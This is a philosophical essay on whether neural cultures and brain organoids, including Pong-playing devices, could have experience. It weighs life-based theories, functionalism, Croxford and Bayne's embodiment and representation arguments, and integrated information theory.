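Seth distinguishes a weak and a strong version of his view. In the weak version, consciousness depends on functions that could in principle be described without mentioning life, but only living systems can perform them. In the strong version, it depends on the living material itself, as digestion depends on real food. He leans towards the strong version, though he says his case "is not watertight and may well be wrong". He also allows that life need not be based on carbon. The biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, comes closer to treating life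 as sufficient for consciousness. Lane proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives it an integrated reading of its own condition, and that this is a physical basis for feeling.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about machines from the physics of metabolism. Metabolism takes place in water at the scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of the cell are too weak to resist these collisions, so they work by slightly biasing the random motion. Such self-maintaining activity might be very hard to achieve at the scale of ordinary machinery, which suggests that the chemistry of life is less accidental than it seems.

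Godfrey-Smith uses these facts against Leibniz's argument that matter can't perceive. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would see only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain perception. Inside an enlarged cell, the visitor would see a storm of charged molecules, and intuitions about cogs are a poor guide to what that storm can produce. This weakens Leibniz's argument, but it doesn't explain how the storm produces experience.

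Godfrey-Smith treats life as only part of the explanation of subjective experience. He attributes "proto-cognition" to bacteria, meaning that they sense events and respond in ways that keep them alive, but he draws on animals and nervous systems to explain experience. He also says that his case against minds in computers can be made within functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Rosenberg (2018) replies in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that the account fails at each stage, from physics to life, from life to proto-cognition and from proto-cognition to experience, largely because metabolism is modular. If its parts are that separable, a cell is more like an ordinary machine than Godfrey-Smith allows.

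| View | Life necessary for experience? | Life sufficient for experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Maturana and Varela | No claim (their subject is cognition) | No claim |
| Jonas | Yes | Yes, for a faint inwardness |
| Di Paolo | No direct claim (his conditions are for sense-making) | No direct claim |
| Thompson in 2022 | Left open | Plausible but unproven |
| Seth | Yes | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | Probably, for minds like ours | No, nervous systems also matter |

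### The argument from life to experience

The shared idea can be put as an argument, although none of these writers states it in exactly this form:

1. Only a system to which things matter can have experience.
2. Things matter only to a system that must act to stay in existence.
3. Only self-producing, precarious systems must act to stay in existence.
4. So only self-producing, precarious systems can have experience.

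If the premises are true, then life, or something very like it, is necessary for experience. The argument doesn't show that it is sufficient, so a person can accept the whole argument and still think that bacteria feel nothing.

**Premise 1.** Many experiences seem not to matter to the person having them. Someone looking at a grey wall has a visual experience but may not care about it. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", beings who see, hear and think but never feel pleasure or pain. If Vulcans are possible, experience doesn't require feelings.

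A defender can reply that the premise is about the system, not each of its experiences. The person looking at the wall also gets hungry and tired. Seth suggests that all conscious experience may rest on a basic, shapeless feeling of being alive, which would be present even when looking at a grey wall. This would explain why every conscious creature we know of has needs. But all these creatures evolved, and natural selection would have given them needs whether or not experience requires them. The Vulcan is therefore hard to rule out on this evidence. The premise is much more secure for sentience, which a Vulcan lacks, than for consciousness in general.

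One objection to premise 2 is that people care about things that don't keep them alive, such as chess, dead relatives and the fate of distant strangers, and some knowingly die for a cause. Defenders of the premise can accept this, because they claim only that a creature must have some stake in its own existence before it can acquire other concerns, much as a person must learn a language before writing poems in it.

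A deeper difficulty is explaining why continuing to exist should matter to a system. A candle flame sustains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it, yet nobody thinks that blowing it out is bad for the flame. Di Paolo would answer that a flame isn't adaptive, since it doesn't detect that it is running low on wax and respond. That separates the flame from the bacterium, but a critic can ask why adding regulation should make persistence valuable.

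Maturana and Varela originally regarded purposes as part of an observer's description of a living system. *Living systems*, which compares their approach with the later enactive one, examines the disagreement over whether to describe organisms in terms of purpose and value. Barrett criticizes the enactive account for giving value a central role without explaining what value is. Defenders can argue that biology needs the idea of value, because a doctor who calls a kidney diseased is judging it by what the body needs. This makes it reasonable to say that poison is bad for a bacterium, but it doesn't establish that the poison bothers the bacterium.

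The word "matters" therefore has two meanings here. If it means that something affects whether the system survives, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 needs an argument for why experience should require this. If it means that the system feels the effect as good or bad, premise 1 is plausible for sentience, but premise 2 then assumes that feeling depends on survival, which is most of what the argument is meant to prove. Thompson's gap lies between these two meanings. The best reply is that felt value evolved from biological value, as Seth's account of bodily prediction suggests. That history would explain how feelings arose in animals, but would leave open whether they could arise in another way.

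**Premise 3.** A robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its charger or it will stop. Seth grants that robots could have real needs for energy and physical repair. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

Jonas's engine example explains how the vacuum cleaner differs from a living cell. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact and will work again when somebody charges it, whereas a starved cell decomposes. Computer memory comes closer to being precarious, because the most common type loses its contents in moments unless a circuit keeps rewriting them. But the dependence runs only one way, because the stored data don't build or repair the circuit.

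Suppose engineers built a machine that had to rebuild its own parts continuously or fall apart. Seth would then say that the machine was, in the relevant sense, alive. This preserves the premise that experience requires life, but "life" now means any self-producing, precarious system, and the argument gives no reason to think that only biology can supply one. Godfrey-Smith's physics gives reason to think such machines would be hard to build, but not that they are impossible.

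Frozen embryos are a counterexample to the premise that living things must always act to stay in existence, because they can last for years with their metabolism stopped. Defenders can restrict the premise to active organisms without weakening their argument much, since nobody supposes that a frozen embryo is having experiences.

### A culture and a matching chip

These theories disagree most clearly with functionalism about two devices that differ as little as possible except that one is alive. An example is a living culture on an electrode array and a hypothetical silicon chip that copies it, with one artificial unit for each neuron. Given any sequence of input pulses, the chip's units would send one another the same signals as the neurons would, at the same moments. Its connections would strengthen and weaken in the same way, and its outputs would be identical. No such chip exists, and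 building one would require far more knowledge of the culture than electrodes now provide.

A computer chip doesn't take in nutrients or replace its own parts, and it can restart from a saved state a year after losing power. Cultured neurons die if their nutrient supply fails, and restoring the supply afterward can't revive them.

A life-based theorist would conclude that the chip has no experience, even if the culture does. The chip produces the same signals, but if Seth is right that some spikes protect the cell that fires them, the matching pulses in the chip protect nothing. Life-based theories differ about the culture. A biopsychist would attribute some feeling at least to the individual cells. Seth's view implies only that the culture isn't ruled out for lack of life. Whether cells that technicians feed in a dish count as a self-maintaining system is a separate question.

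Other theorists think experience requires neurons but not life. Searle thought that the brain's biological processes cause consciousness, and that copying their formal pattern leaves out the causes. Electromagnetic field theories identify the physical basis of conscious states with the fields that active neurons produce. These theorists would also deny that the chip has experience, because it lacks the membranes, chemicals and fields of real neurons. They would allow that the culture might have some if its neurons were active in the right way, whether the neurons maintained themselves or a machine kept them intact. They therefore agree with life-based theorists about the chip and the culture, but for different reasons. If somebody altered the chip to reproduce the neurons' electromagnetic fields, a field theorist might have to change the verdict, but a life-based theorist would not.

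Functionalists hold that mental states depend on organisation, so if the culture and the chip share the organisation that matters, either both have experience or neither does. Most functionalists would probably say that neither does, because neither has anything like the organisation of a conscious mind.

Functionalists often defend this equal treatment with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person still behaves normally and says that everything looks as vivid as before. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person sincerely denied any change. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind.

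The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because if living cells do matter, then experience would change during the operation whether or not the person noticed. Godfrey-Smith doubts that the replacement parts could ever match neurons, since metabolism, electrical fields and fine timing all affect how neurons behave. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

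The thought experiment is also less persuasive for a culture than for a person. It persuades largely because the patient insists that nothing has changed. A culture makes no reports about its experience, so if silicon replaced its neurons one by one and some dim feeling faded, nobody would be sincerely saying something false. A functionalist who wants to apply the result to the culture has to argue that what holds for human minds also holds for simpler ones.

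Seth also argues, against functionalists who think computation is enough, that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, because rain consists of water, while addition consists in getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. The dispute is over which of them experience resembles. The units of the chip in this comparison also send real electrical pulses, not just simulated ones, but the chip has no metabolism.

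Functionalists still have to decide which of the culture's activities belong to its organisation. If only the signalling counts, the chip is a complete copy. But a functionalist could also count the cells' self-repair, since it is an activity with its own causes and effects. The chip would then be an incomplete copy, and the functionalist could agree with Seth that the culture might have experience and the chip might not.

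## Whether isolated neural tissue meets the life-based conditions

Every neuron in a culture is alive, so a culture meets the simplest life-based condition. But life-based theories require more than living parts. A need must belong to something, as hunger belongs to a dog rather than to its stomach cells or its kennel. If there were experience in a biological processor, it might belong to a single neuron, the whole culture or organoid, the tissue together with its life support, or the tissue together with its simulated world.

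Isolated neural tissue can be tested against the five conditions that life-based theories set for a living individual: it produces its own parts, makes its own boundary, is precarious (it falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going), regulates its own state, and acts in ways that help it survive.

| Condition | Single neuron | Culture or organoid | Tissue with life support | Tissue with simulated world |
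|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces its own parts | Yes | Partly | No, people build the machines | No, people write the software |
| Makes its own boundary | Yes | Flat culture no, organoid partly | No | No |
| Is precarious | Yes | Partly | Only the cells are | No, the tissue outlives the game |
| Regulates its own state | Yes | Firing yes, oxygen and temperature no | Yes, but mostly through the machines | Only the state of the game |
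| Acts to survive | To a small extent | Hardly at all | Only through machines and technicians | No |

### From the cell to the game

A single neuron meets the life-based conditions best. It builds its own proteins and much of its own membrane, and it has to keep doing so because most of its proteins last only days or weeks. It is also precarious, because pumps in its membrane must constantly push out sodium. If the cell runs out of energy, sodium and water flood in, and it swells and dies. Neurons also regulate themselves. If an experimenter silences a culture with a drug for two days, the neurons make their synapses more sensitive, and once the drug is gone they fire faster than before.

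An action that serves a neuron's survival is harder to find, since a neuron can't swim towards food as a bacterium can. The nearest example comes from the developing body, where many neurons die unless their fibres reach cells that release proteins the neurons need.

If biopsychism were true, each of these cells would have some feeling, but the culture as a whole might not. A drop of pond water may hold 200,000 bacteria without being a subject. A biopsychist also has to explain how the billions of cells in a brain make up one subject. The natural explanation is that the whole animal is a self-maintaining individual, and a culture would have to be one too in order to count as a subject.

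In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) think consciousness requires metabolic closure, a demanding standard under which the activity of the whole organism must produce and maintain each of its components. Cells in a flat culture do support one another. For example, glia absorb glutamate, a signalling chemical that kills neurons if it builds up. But if a technician scraped half the cells off the chip, the rest would carry on as a smaller culture. A mouse cut in half dies because its organs depend on one another. A flatworm cut in half may survive, but it regrows the missing half, whereas a flat culture has no overall form to restore.

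An organoid does somewhat better, because its stem cells go on producing new neurons and glia for months and the tissue has a shape of its own. Its surface is still a poor boundary, since fluid seeps through it and cutting the organoid just exposes a new surface. Organoids that model the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes cerebrospinal fluid, are an exception, because they make their own fluid and enclose it behind a selective barrier.

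Cellular responses that aid survival in the body can also fail in an organoid. Cells short of oxygen release a protein called VEGF, which in an animal makes nearby blood vessels grow towards them and bring more oxygen. An organoid in a dish has no vessels to respond, so its core dies.

The culture might qualify under a looser standard. Nasuto and Bishop's earlier paper, *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, distinguishes autopoiesis from organisational closure, a broader idea that also covers nervous systems and social systems. Firing in a culture triggers more firing and changes the synapses it travels through, so the culture's activity may form a closed network in this sense. But if social systems can also have organisational closure, finding it in a culture is poor evidence of experience.

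Counting the life-support equipment as part of the candidate does not make it any more alive. The pumps and heaters in a CL1 keep the cells alive, but the cells don't build or repair them, and after a power cut the cells would die while the equipment stayed intact. The combined device does regulate temperature and gases, but so does an ordinary incubator. Including the technicians, who can repair everything, would add self-maintenance, but living people would be doing it.

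A simulated world does even less to help the tissue meet the life-based conditions. A programmer decides which electrodes deliver sensory input and which control movement, and could reassign them between sessions. In the Pong experiment by Kagan and colleagues, hitting or missing the ball changed only the electrical pulses the neurons received afterward, not their supply of nutrients.

### Self-organisation and life support

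The best evidence that an organoid is an individual is how much it does unaided, including arranging its own neurons. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that researchers who improve nutrients and scaffolds are "supporting, rather than causing" any consciousness that might emerge. They also cite Velasco and colleagues (2019), who pointed out that organoids had disproved the assumption that the human brain could develop only inside an embryo. Wood and colleagues suspect that current doubts about organoid consciousness will also prove wrong.

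An organoid's cells organise themselves into its form, which is a good reason not to class it with chips and other artefacts. But a system can produce its own form without maintaining itself. A snowflake, for example, forms on its own but does nothing to keep itself from melting. An incubator maintains an organoid's temperature, and the organoid dies if technicians stop preparing and replacing the fluid around it.

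Some hospital patients also depend on outside support, so this dependence is weaker evidence than it looks that the organoid isn't a self-maintaining individual. Dialysis patients rely on a machine to clean their blood, typically for about four hours three times a week, and they are obviously conscious. A heart-lung machine can keep a person alive, though patients on one are usually under anaesthetic. But people with failing lungs sometimes spend days or weeks connected to a related device that pumps their blood through an artificial lung, and some of them are awake, talk and walk around the ward. If depending on an external system for oxygen disqualified something from being a living individual, it would disqualify these patients.

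No organism is self-sufficient. A tapeworm, for example, lives at its host's temperature and on food its host has digested. The objection to organoids therefore can't be only that they depend on outside help.

A better version of the objection compares what the machine does with what the living thing still does. A dialysis machine does only the kidneys' work, while the patient's heart, lungs, liver and gut continue to maintain one another. An organoid depends on equipment for almost everything above the level of the cell. A fetus is a closer comparison, since its mother supplies its oxygen, food and warmth and removes its waste. However, the placenta grows largely from the embryo's own cells and the fetus's heart pumps blood through it, whereas an organoid grows no organ to feed itself.

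Patients' brains also detect what their bodies need. Cells in the brainstem monitor the acidity of the blood and help produce the urge to breathe, and cells in the hypothalamus monitor its saltiness and help produce thirst. These cells can keep working even when a ventilator breathes for the patient. A culture of cortical neurons has no such cells and no blood to monitor. Researchers have grown organoids that resemble the hypothalamus, but these also have no body to regulate.

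A defender of organoid consciousness can argue from a case in which surgeons replace a patient's organs with machines, one at a time, until only the brain is left. It seems arbitrary to claim that the person stops having experiences at any particular replacement. Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli respond to cases like this by arguing that a vat capable of keeping a brain working normally would have to do so much of what a body does that it would amount to a substitute body.

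Their reply is plausible because a brain's activity and its upkeep affect each other. When neurons in one region fire more, nearby blood vessels widen within seconds and bring more blood, a change that functional brain scans detect. The brain's activity also alters breathing and heart rate, and leads the animal to look for food. A technician who feeds a CL1 every three days does so regardless of how its neurons have been firing. Unlike the patient's brain activity, the culture's activity has almost no effect on its supplies, and this is the important difference between them.

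### A culture fed according to its score

An engineer could make supplies depend on activity. Suppose that a pump gives a Pong culture one unit of sugar for every ball it returns, that the culture uses half a unit for every ball it faces, and that it starts with a reserve of 50 units. If p is the share of balls it returns, then after n balls the reserve is

E(n) = 50 + n(p − 0.5).

In the main Pong experiment by Kagan and colleagues, human cultures typically returned 40% of balls in the first five minutes and about 53% afterward. That small improvement would be enough to keep a culture alive, because at 53% its sugar reserve would slowly grow. If the culture stayed at 40%, it would run out of sugar after 500 balls and starve. If it played only as well as an empty chip, which returned about 47%, it would run out after about 1,670.

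In this design, starvation would begin far too late to correct a miss, because nutrient fluid normally lasts for days, whereas synapses adjust to events milliseconds or seconds apart. The engineer could use a tiny chamber in which sugar ran low within minutes, but would probably still need the electrical feedback to train the culture. A second culture should receive the same sugar supply as the first, regardless of its own score, to show whether any improvement came from the link between score and sugar or from changes in the sugar supply alone.

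Some life-based theorists would consider this an important change because a culture fed according to its score has something to lose, unlike Jonas's torpedo. This is true even though an engineer chose the rule. A rat that presses a lever for food also follows a rule someone else chose, but the hunger still belongs to the rat. However, the rat was hungry before anyone built the lever, and the culture has nothing that corresponds to hunger unless low sugar changes how it behaves.

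Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity can be tested in a culture whose sugar supply depends on how well it plays the game. To be adaptive, the culture would have to respond to falling sugar in a way that tended to restore the supply, for instance by playing more accurately. An experimenter could lower the sugar slightly and see whether play improved. A culture that played equally well whether well fed or nearly starved would depend on the game without regulating anything. Ordinary neurons would probably play worse as sugar fell, since starved cells eventually stop firing, and the paddle would no longer move.

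Even a culture that passed would not satisfy Bishop and Nasuto, because the cells would not produce or maintain the pump. Thompson could say that the culture was making sense of its situation, but he would still see a gap between that and feeling anything. Seth thinks experience grew out of the brain's control of the body, so he would have reason to take the culture more seriously, but he does not think that life and self-regulation guarantee experience. A functionalist would care about the new loop only as a pattern of organisation, and would treat a robot that played Pong for battery charge the same way if its organisation matched.

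The change matters most for Mark Solms's theory, which ties unpleasantness to bodily needs. A miss would now deprive the culture of something it needs, which would give Milford and colleagues more reason to worry that missing might be unpleasant.

It is also unclear why the link between score and supply should matter. Imagine a second culture whose pump replays the score-fed culture's supply, and which goes through exactly the same internal states, firing the same spikes and building the same proteins. They differ only in that the score-fed culture would have starved if it had played worse. If only that culture has experiences, then its having them depends on a starvation that never happened.

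Theorists who see experience as a relation between an organism and its surroundings may accept that result, but anyone who thinks experience depends on what happens inside the tissue has to reject it. Those who reject it can still say that a link between action and survival matters, because over time it shapes the tissue in ways a fixed supply would not. On that view, the tissue's history matters more than the pump's position at a given moment.

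### Two meanings of embodiment

Kagan and colleagues claim that the game gives a culture a kind of body. In their usage, embodiment requires a separation between internal and external states, and feedback about how the system's actions affect its environment. They argue that a closed loop provides both. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023; SBI stands for synthetic biological intelligence) similarly uses the term "embodiment" for an internal system that can act on an external environment and be acted on by it.

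Feedback of this kind affects how neural tissue works. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments on mice in which disrupting the link between movement and vision altered the visual cortex. But their definition of embodiment requires only a closed feedback loop, so a thermostat meets it, just as it meets their definition of sentience.

Enactivists regard the mind as something an organism does in its surroundings. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, quoted in *Enaction for QBists* (2024), writes that "in the brain itself there is no experience, no consciousness, no thoughts". He locates experience in the interaction between organism and environment. The same paper compares a brain without a body to a car engine without a car, which can run but can't drive anywhere. Some enactivists emphasise the loop between sensing and moving, which a simulated world might supply. Others, following Varela, also require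 a living body with needs, which a simulated world can't supply by itself.

Nasuto and Bishop adapt Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to explain why they think needs are essential. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule-book. With enough rules, he can give sensible answers about things outside the room. But when somebody asks in Chinese whether he is hungry, the rules can't connect the symbols to his own hunger. If nobody opened the door, he would starve without being able to ask for food.

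They argue that giving a robot more sensors would only lengthen the rule-book, because the new signals would still be about the outside world. They extend the argument to hybrids of living tissue and computers. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, develops it as a critique of recent robotics and neuroscience.

Searle's argument applies less directly to a culture than to a computer. He argued against the claim that following a program is enough for understanding, but neurons don't follow a program, and they do have metabolic needs. Pong still lacks a connection between those needs and what the cells' signals are used for, because the pulses carry information about the ball but not about the cells' supply of sugar. Feeding the cells according to their score would create that connection, although crudely.

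### Croxford and Bayne's argument

The most detailed argument against experience in organoids does not depend on the claim that experience requires a living body with needs. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) consider organoids with no sensory input or motor output. One review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, and none has general support, so they look for constraints that most theories share and find two.

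Their argument from embodiment has this form:

1. Only a brain with a history of having a body, and of sensing and acting on the world, has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness.
2. A disembodied organoid has no such history.
3. So a disembodied organoid has no genuine chance of supporting consciousness.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Croxford and Bayne could have supported premise 1 with a stronger enactive claim, but they think that claim is too controversial. Thompson and Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without a body, which might go through all its usual states without digesting anything. Croxford and Bayne reply that seeing may be a relation to an object, but hallucinating and dreaming don't seem to be. They therefore require a history of interaction and allow that a brain that has lost its body might remain conscious for a time.

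This also lets them answer the objection that people have vivid experiences while dreaming, or when a surgeon stimulates the cortex. Those experiences occur in brains that spent years connected to a body. Nobody has evidence that stimulating a piece of visual cortex in a dish produces an experience.

They offer two main reasons for the premise. First, every system known to be conscious has had a body. They compare consciousness to reading: we can imagine a creature that can read without ever having encountered a text, but in fact only creatures that have encountered texts can read. Second, interaction shapes the brain. Genes set up the connections between neurons only roughly, and the brain needs activity from the senses and muscles to strengthen some and prune others. People born with cataracts have lasting trouble seeing fine detail and shapes if the cataracts are removed only after the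 age of ten, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults regain normal vision as soon as the cataracts are removed, even decades later.

The evidence from known cases is weaker than it looks, because until recently all brain tissue grew inside animals. Nobody could have come across a conscious brain without a bodily history, even if one were possible. The comparison with reading is also partly circular, because we know that reading is learned, but whether consciousness has to develop through interaction is the point in dispute. Croxford and Bayne accept that the known cases don't prove their premise, and claim only that these cases shift the burden of proof.

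The cataract cases show that a history of seeing affects how well people see, but not that it determines whether they have experiences at all. The patients were conscious before surgery and had visual experiences after it. Fully supporting the premise would require evidence that a brain deprived of all interaction fails to become conscious, and no human case could ethically provide that.

Wood and colleagues dispute the developmental evidence more directly. They point out that markers of the prefrontal and occipital cortex, areas often associated with consciousness, appear in organoids that have never had any input, but concede that these markers are scattered and lack the layered architecture of a real brain. An organoid can evidently begin to form these kinds of tissue without a body, but it has not been shown to develop them fully.

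The disagreement is partly about which organ makes the best comparison. Wood and colleagues note that heart organoids begin to beat by themselves once they are mature enough. They beat even without blood to pump, whereas a stomach can't digest without food. A brain organoid might develop experience on its own if experience is like beating, but not if it is like digestion, however much the tissue grows in a dish. Croxford and Bayne take a third position, that the tissue might work alone once it has matured but can't mature properly alone. I know of no observation of organoids that settles this.

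Their other argument concerns representation, a state that stands for something, as a map stands for a city:

1. Only systems that have representations are candidates for consciousness.
2. A state is a representation only if some system uses it, or is ready to use it, as one.
3. A disembodied organoid is very unlikely to have, or to develop, the ability to use its states in this way.
4. So a disembodied organoid is very unlikely to be a candidate for consciousness.

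Many theories support premise 1. On some, a representation becomes conscious when it is widely available to guide thought and action. On others, it becomes conscious when the mind represents it. Croxford and Bayne admit that several views don't require representations, including the theory that conscious states are simply brain states, and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole. They reply that some of these views also allow for consciousness in thermostats, and so give no special reason to worry about organoids. That reply is reasonable for integrated information theory but weaker for the brain-state theory, on which living neural tissue is clearly a better candidate for consciousness than a thermostat.

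The argument for premise 2 compares organoids to seaweed on a beach that happens to form the word "dragon", which isn't a word unless somebody treats it as one. Similarly, an organoid might develop a pattern of connections like the map of the body in a human cortex, but the pattern alone wouldn't represent a body, because a 3D-printed copy of the map would share the pattern without representing one.

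Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, because neurons in an organoid do respond to one another. If one group's firing changes a second group's activity, the second group is arguably using the first group's signal. To answer this objection, Croxford and Bayne need a stricter definition of use, in which a signal guides something that can succeed or fail. A frog that snaps at a passing leaf has made a mistake, because it needed a fly. It's hard to say what would count as a mistake inside an isolated organoid. The stricter definition brings their argument close to the life-based one, since an organism's needs are the most obvious source of success and failure.

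### Whether the argument covers closed-loop processors

Croxford and Bayne say their conclusion doesn't extend to organoids connected to robots or computers, or implanted in animals. Such systems need not violate either constraint, and Croxford and Bayne think there may be a strong case for caution about them. Milford and colleagues similarly point out that DishBrain has inputs and outputs. Some writers had treated organoids as less of a moral concern because they lacked these. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* therefore doesn't prove that a neural culture playing Pong can't be conscious.

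A system that falls outside Croxford and Bayne's argument can still do badly by its standards. They think a history of interaction matters because it organises the tissue, and present devices have interacted very little. A DishBrain session lasted 20 minutes. Human neurons prepared by one of the team's two methods did not fire in synchronised bursts until day 73, so much of their wiring formed over weeks with no environment to respond to. The game then reached them through eight stimulating electrodes, whereas a human optic nerve has about a million fibres. The cultures also showed no robust improvement from one day to the next, so the interaction seems to have had little lasting effect.

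The representation constraint is easier to satisfy. In the Santa Cruz pole-balancing experiment, the firing that the software used to push the cart came to track the pole's angle. If the software counts as part of the system, the firing plausibly represents the pole. This is less clear if the tissue itself has to use the representation. Satisfying this constraint would not be much evidence of consciousness, since Croxford and Bayne think laptops and self-driving cars clearly have representations.

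The case for meeting the life-based conditions is weaker for the reservoir devices than for the game-playing ones. In the Braille study, for example, the organoids' activity had no effect on their next input, and only a classifier outside the tissue used their responses.

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, list further gaps while assessing the Pong culture against global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. They note that the culture has no long-term memory and no value system, which would rank outcomes as better or worse. Without long-term memory, a history of interaction can't build up. Without a value system, a miss is an error only by the programmer's standards. (They think a different theory does favour consciousness in the culture.)

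Croxford and Bayne's reasons therefore still count against current closed-loop devices, though less strongly than against an isolated organoid. That could change for a culture that lived for months in a rich environment and kept what it learned. The CL1 has an advertised lifetime of six months, so such an experiment is possible in principle.

### Changes that would alter the verdict

*Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* treats the lack of blood vessels as the main limit on organoids. Adding vessels would allow larger and more mature tissue. But if a mechanical pump drove the flow at a fixed rate, the organoid would be no closer to maintaining itself, and it would still have no history of sensing or acting. Adding vessels would matter more if active neurons could widen the ones that fed them, as they do in a brain.

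Assembloids, which are organoids joined together, can already make a muscle twitch, and organoids can respond to light, as Lavazza (2021) notes in *‘Consciousnessoids’*. An assembloid with both abilities would have an input and an output made of living tissue. For the twitch to count as action in Croxford and Bayne's sense, it would have to change what the tissue sensed next. The life-based conditions would instead require a link between the neural tissue and the organs that keep it alive. For example, a neural organoid might control the rate of a heart organoid that pumped its nutrient fluid. Each would then depend on the other, and the pair would have a much better claim to be a living individual than any current device.

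A robot that carried a culture around for months could give it a long and varied history of sensing and acting, which would largely remove Croxford and Bayne's objection. This might also satisfy enactivists who emphasise the loop between sensing and moving. It would not satisfy Nasuto and Bishop, because the robot's needs for electricity and repair aren't the needs of the cells. Designers could bring these needs closer together by making the robot find nutrient fluid for the cells and signal the neurons when the fluid ran low.

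Transplanting an organoid into an animal changes the tissue's situation the most, and researchers have already done it. In 2022 a Stanford University team led by Sergiu Pașca reported that human cortical organoids transplanted into newborn rats had grown and connected with the rats' brains. Touching a rat's whiskers made some of the human neurons fire, and by stimulating the human cells with light, the team could influence when trained rats licked for water. The tissue had a blood supply and a history of interaction as part of the body of an animal that had to feed itself to survive.

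In this case, the rat, rather than the transplanted tissue, meets all the life-based conditions. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* adds that organoids for transplantation usually model a single region, so they are unlikely to be conscious beforehand if consciousness needs a broad network. After transplantation, the human neurons are part of an animal that almost certainly has experiences already, and researchers have to ask whether the new tissue changes what the rat can feel.

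## Brain structure and brain activity as evidence of consciousness

Most neuroscientific theories of consciousness don't start from life or bodily needs. Researchers compare what human brains do when people are conscious of something and when they aren't, for example when a person sees a faint image or misses it, and build a theory around the difference. The theory then suggests what to look for in a dish. Five influential theories give these verdicts on present devices:

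| Theory | Requirement | What cultures and organoids have | What they lack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | A whole whose causal power exceeds that of its parts | Dense two-way connections | Nothing strictly required | Probably conscious, perhaps to a tiny degree |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later to earlier stages of perception | Local feedback loops | Distinct sensory stages | Probably not conscious |
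| Global workspace | Information shared among many specialised systems | Bursts that spread through the tissue | Specialised systems to share with | Not conscious |
| Higher-order | Representation of one's own mental states | Neurons that respond to other neurons | Any sign of self-monitoring | Not conscious |
| Midbrain-based | A hub that weighs needs and selects actions | Midbrain cells, in some organoids | The hub's layout, and a body to guide | Not conscious |

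Experiments haven't settled which theory is right, if any. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories, in which 256 people looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex while a picture stayed in view, but the team did not find it. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Supporters of both theories still hold them.

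### Why integrated information theory is so permissive

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. He started from the observation that each experience is one of a vast number a person could have had, and that each is unified, so nobody sees an object's shape separately from its colour. He inferred that the physical basis of consciousness must have many possible states and work as a single whole. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how far a system meets both conditions.

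A simplified version of the calculation uses two cells, A and B, each either on or off. Let I be the number of bits that a system's present state reveals about its previous state. Then

Φ = I(A and B together) − [I(A alone) + I(B alone)].

Suppose each cell copies the other's last state. The pair's present state then determines its previous state exactly, which is 2 bits of information. Neither cell alone gives any information about its own previous state, because its present state was copied from the other cell, so Φ is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. If each cell instead keeps its own state, the pair still gives 2 bits, but each cell alone gives 1 bit about its own previous state, so Φ is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0.

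In current versions of the theory, Φ depends on the effect of cutting connections in one direction at a time, using the cut that makes the least difference. A chain of cells that passes signals only forwards has a Φ of zero, because it has no backward connections and a cut in that direction changes nothing. Neurons in a dish connect in loops, so at least some groups of them almost certainly have a Φ above zero. The theory sets no minimum size for consciousness and doesn't require senses, movement, memory or a particular brain region. Wood and colleagues note that its supporters also accept dreams as examples of experience without outside input.

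Montoya and Montoya conclude that this is the only theory they examined on which the Pong culture could be conscious. They are probably right that its Φ is above zero, but they infer this from the neurons' firing rates, which don't measure integration. In the example above, two cells that don't affect each other can be on as much of the time as two that copy each other. Montoya and Montoya also infer that Φ is high, partly because the culture played better when it received denser information about the ball, but a better score doesn't measure integration either.

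Nobody has calculated Φ for a culture. A culture of n cells can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for only 100 cells. Researchers use approximations for larger systems, but different approximations can rank the same systems differently.

Wood and colleagues limit their argument to assembloids and organoids with several brain regions, partly because they expect these to integrate more information. Integrated information theory doesn't support such a sharp limit. Its defenders place human consciousness mainly in a grid-like network at the back of the cortex, so a well-organised patch of one region might integrate more information than several loosely connected regions.

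The main objection to the theory is that it counts too many systems as conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing anyone would consider intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Even if the theory is correct, a system with a Φ barely above zero is barely conscious, and a positive Φ doesn't imply that its experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

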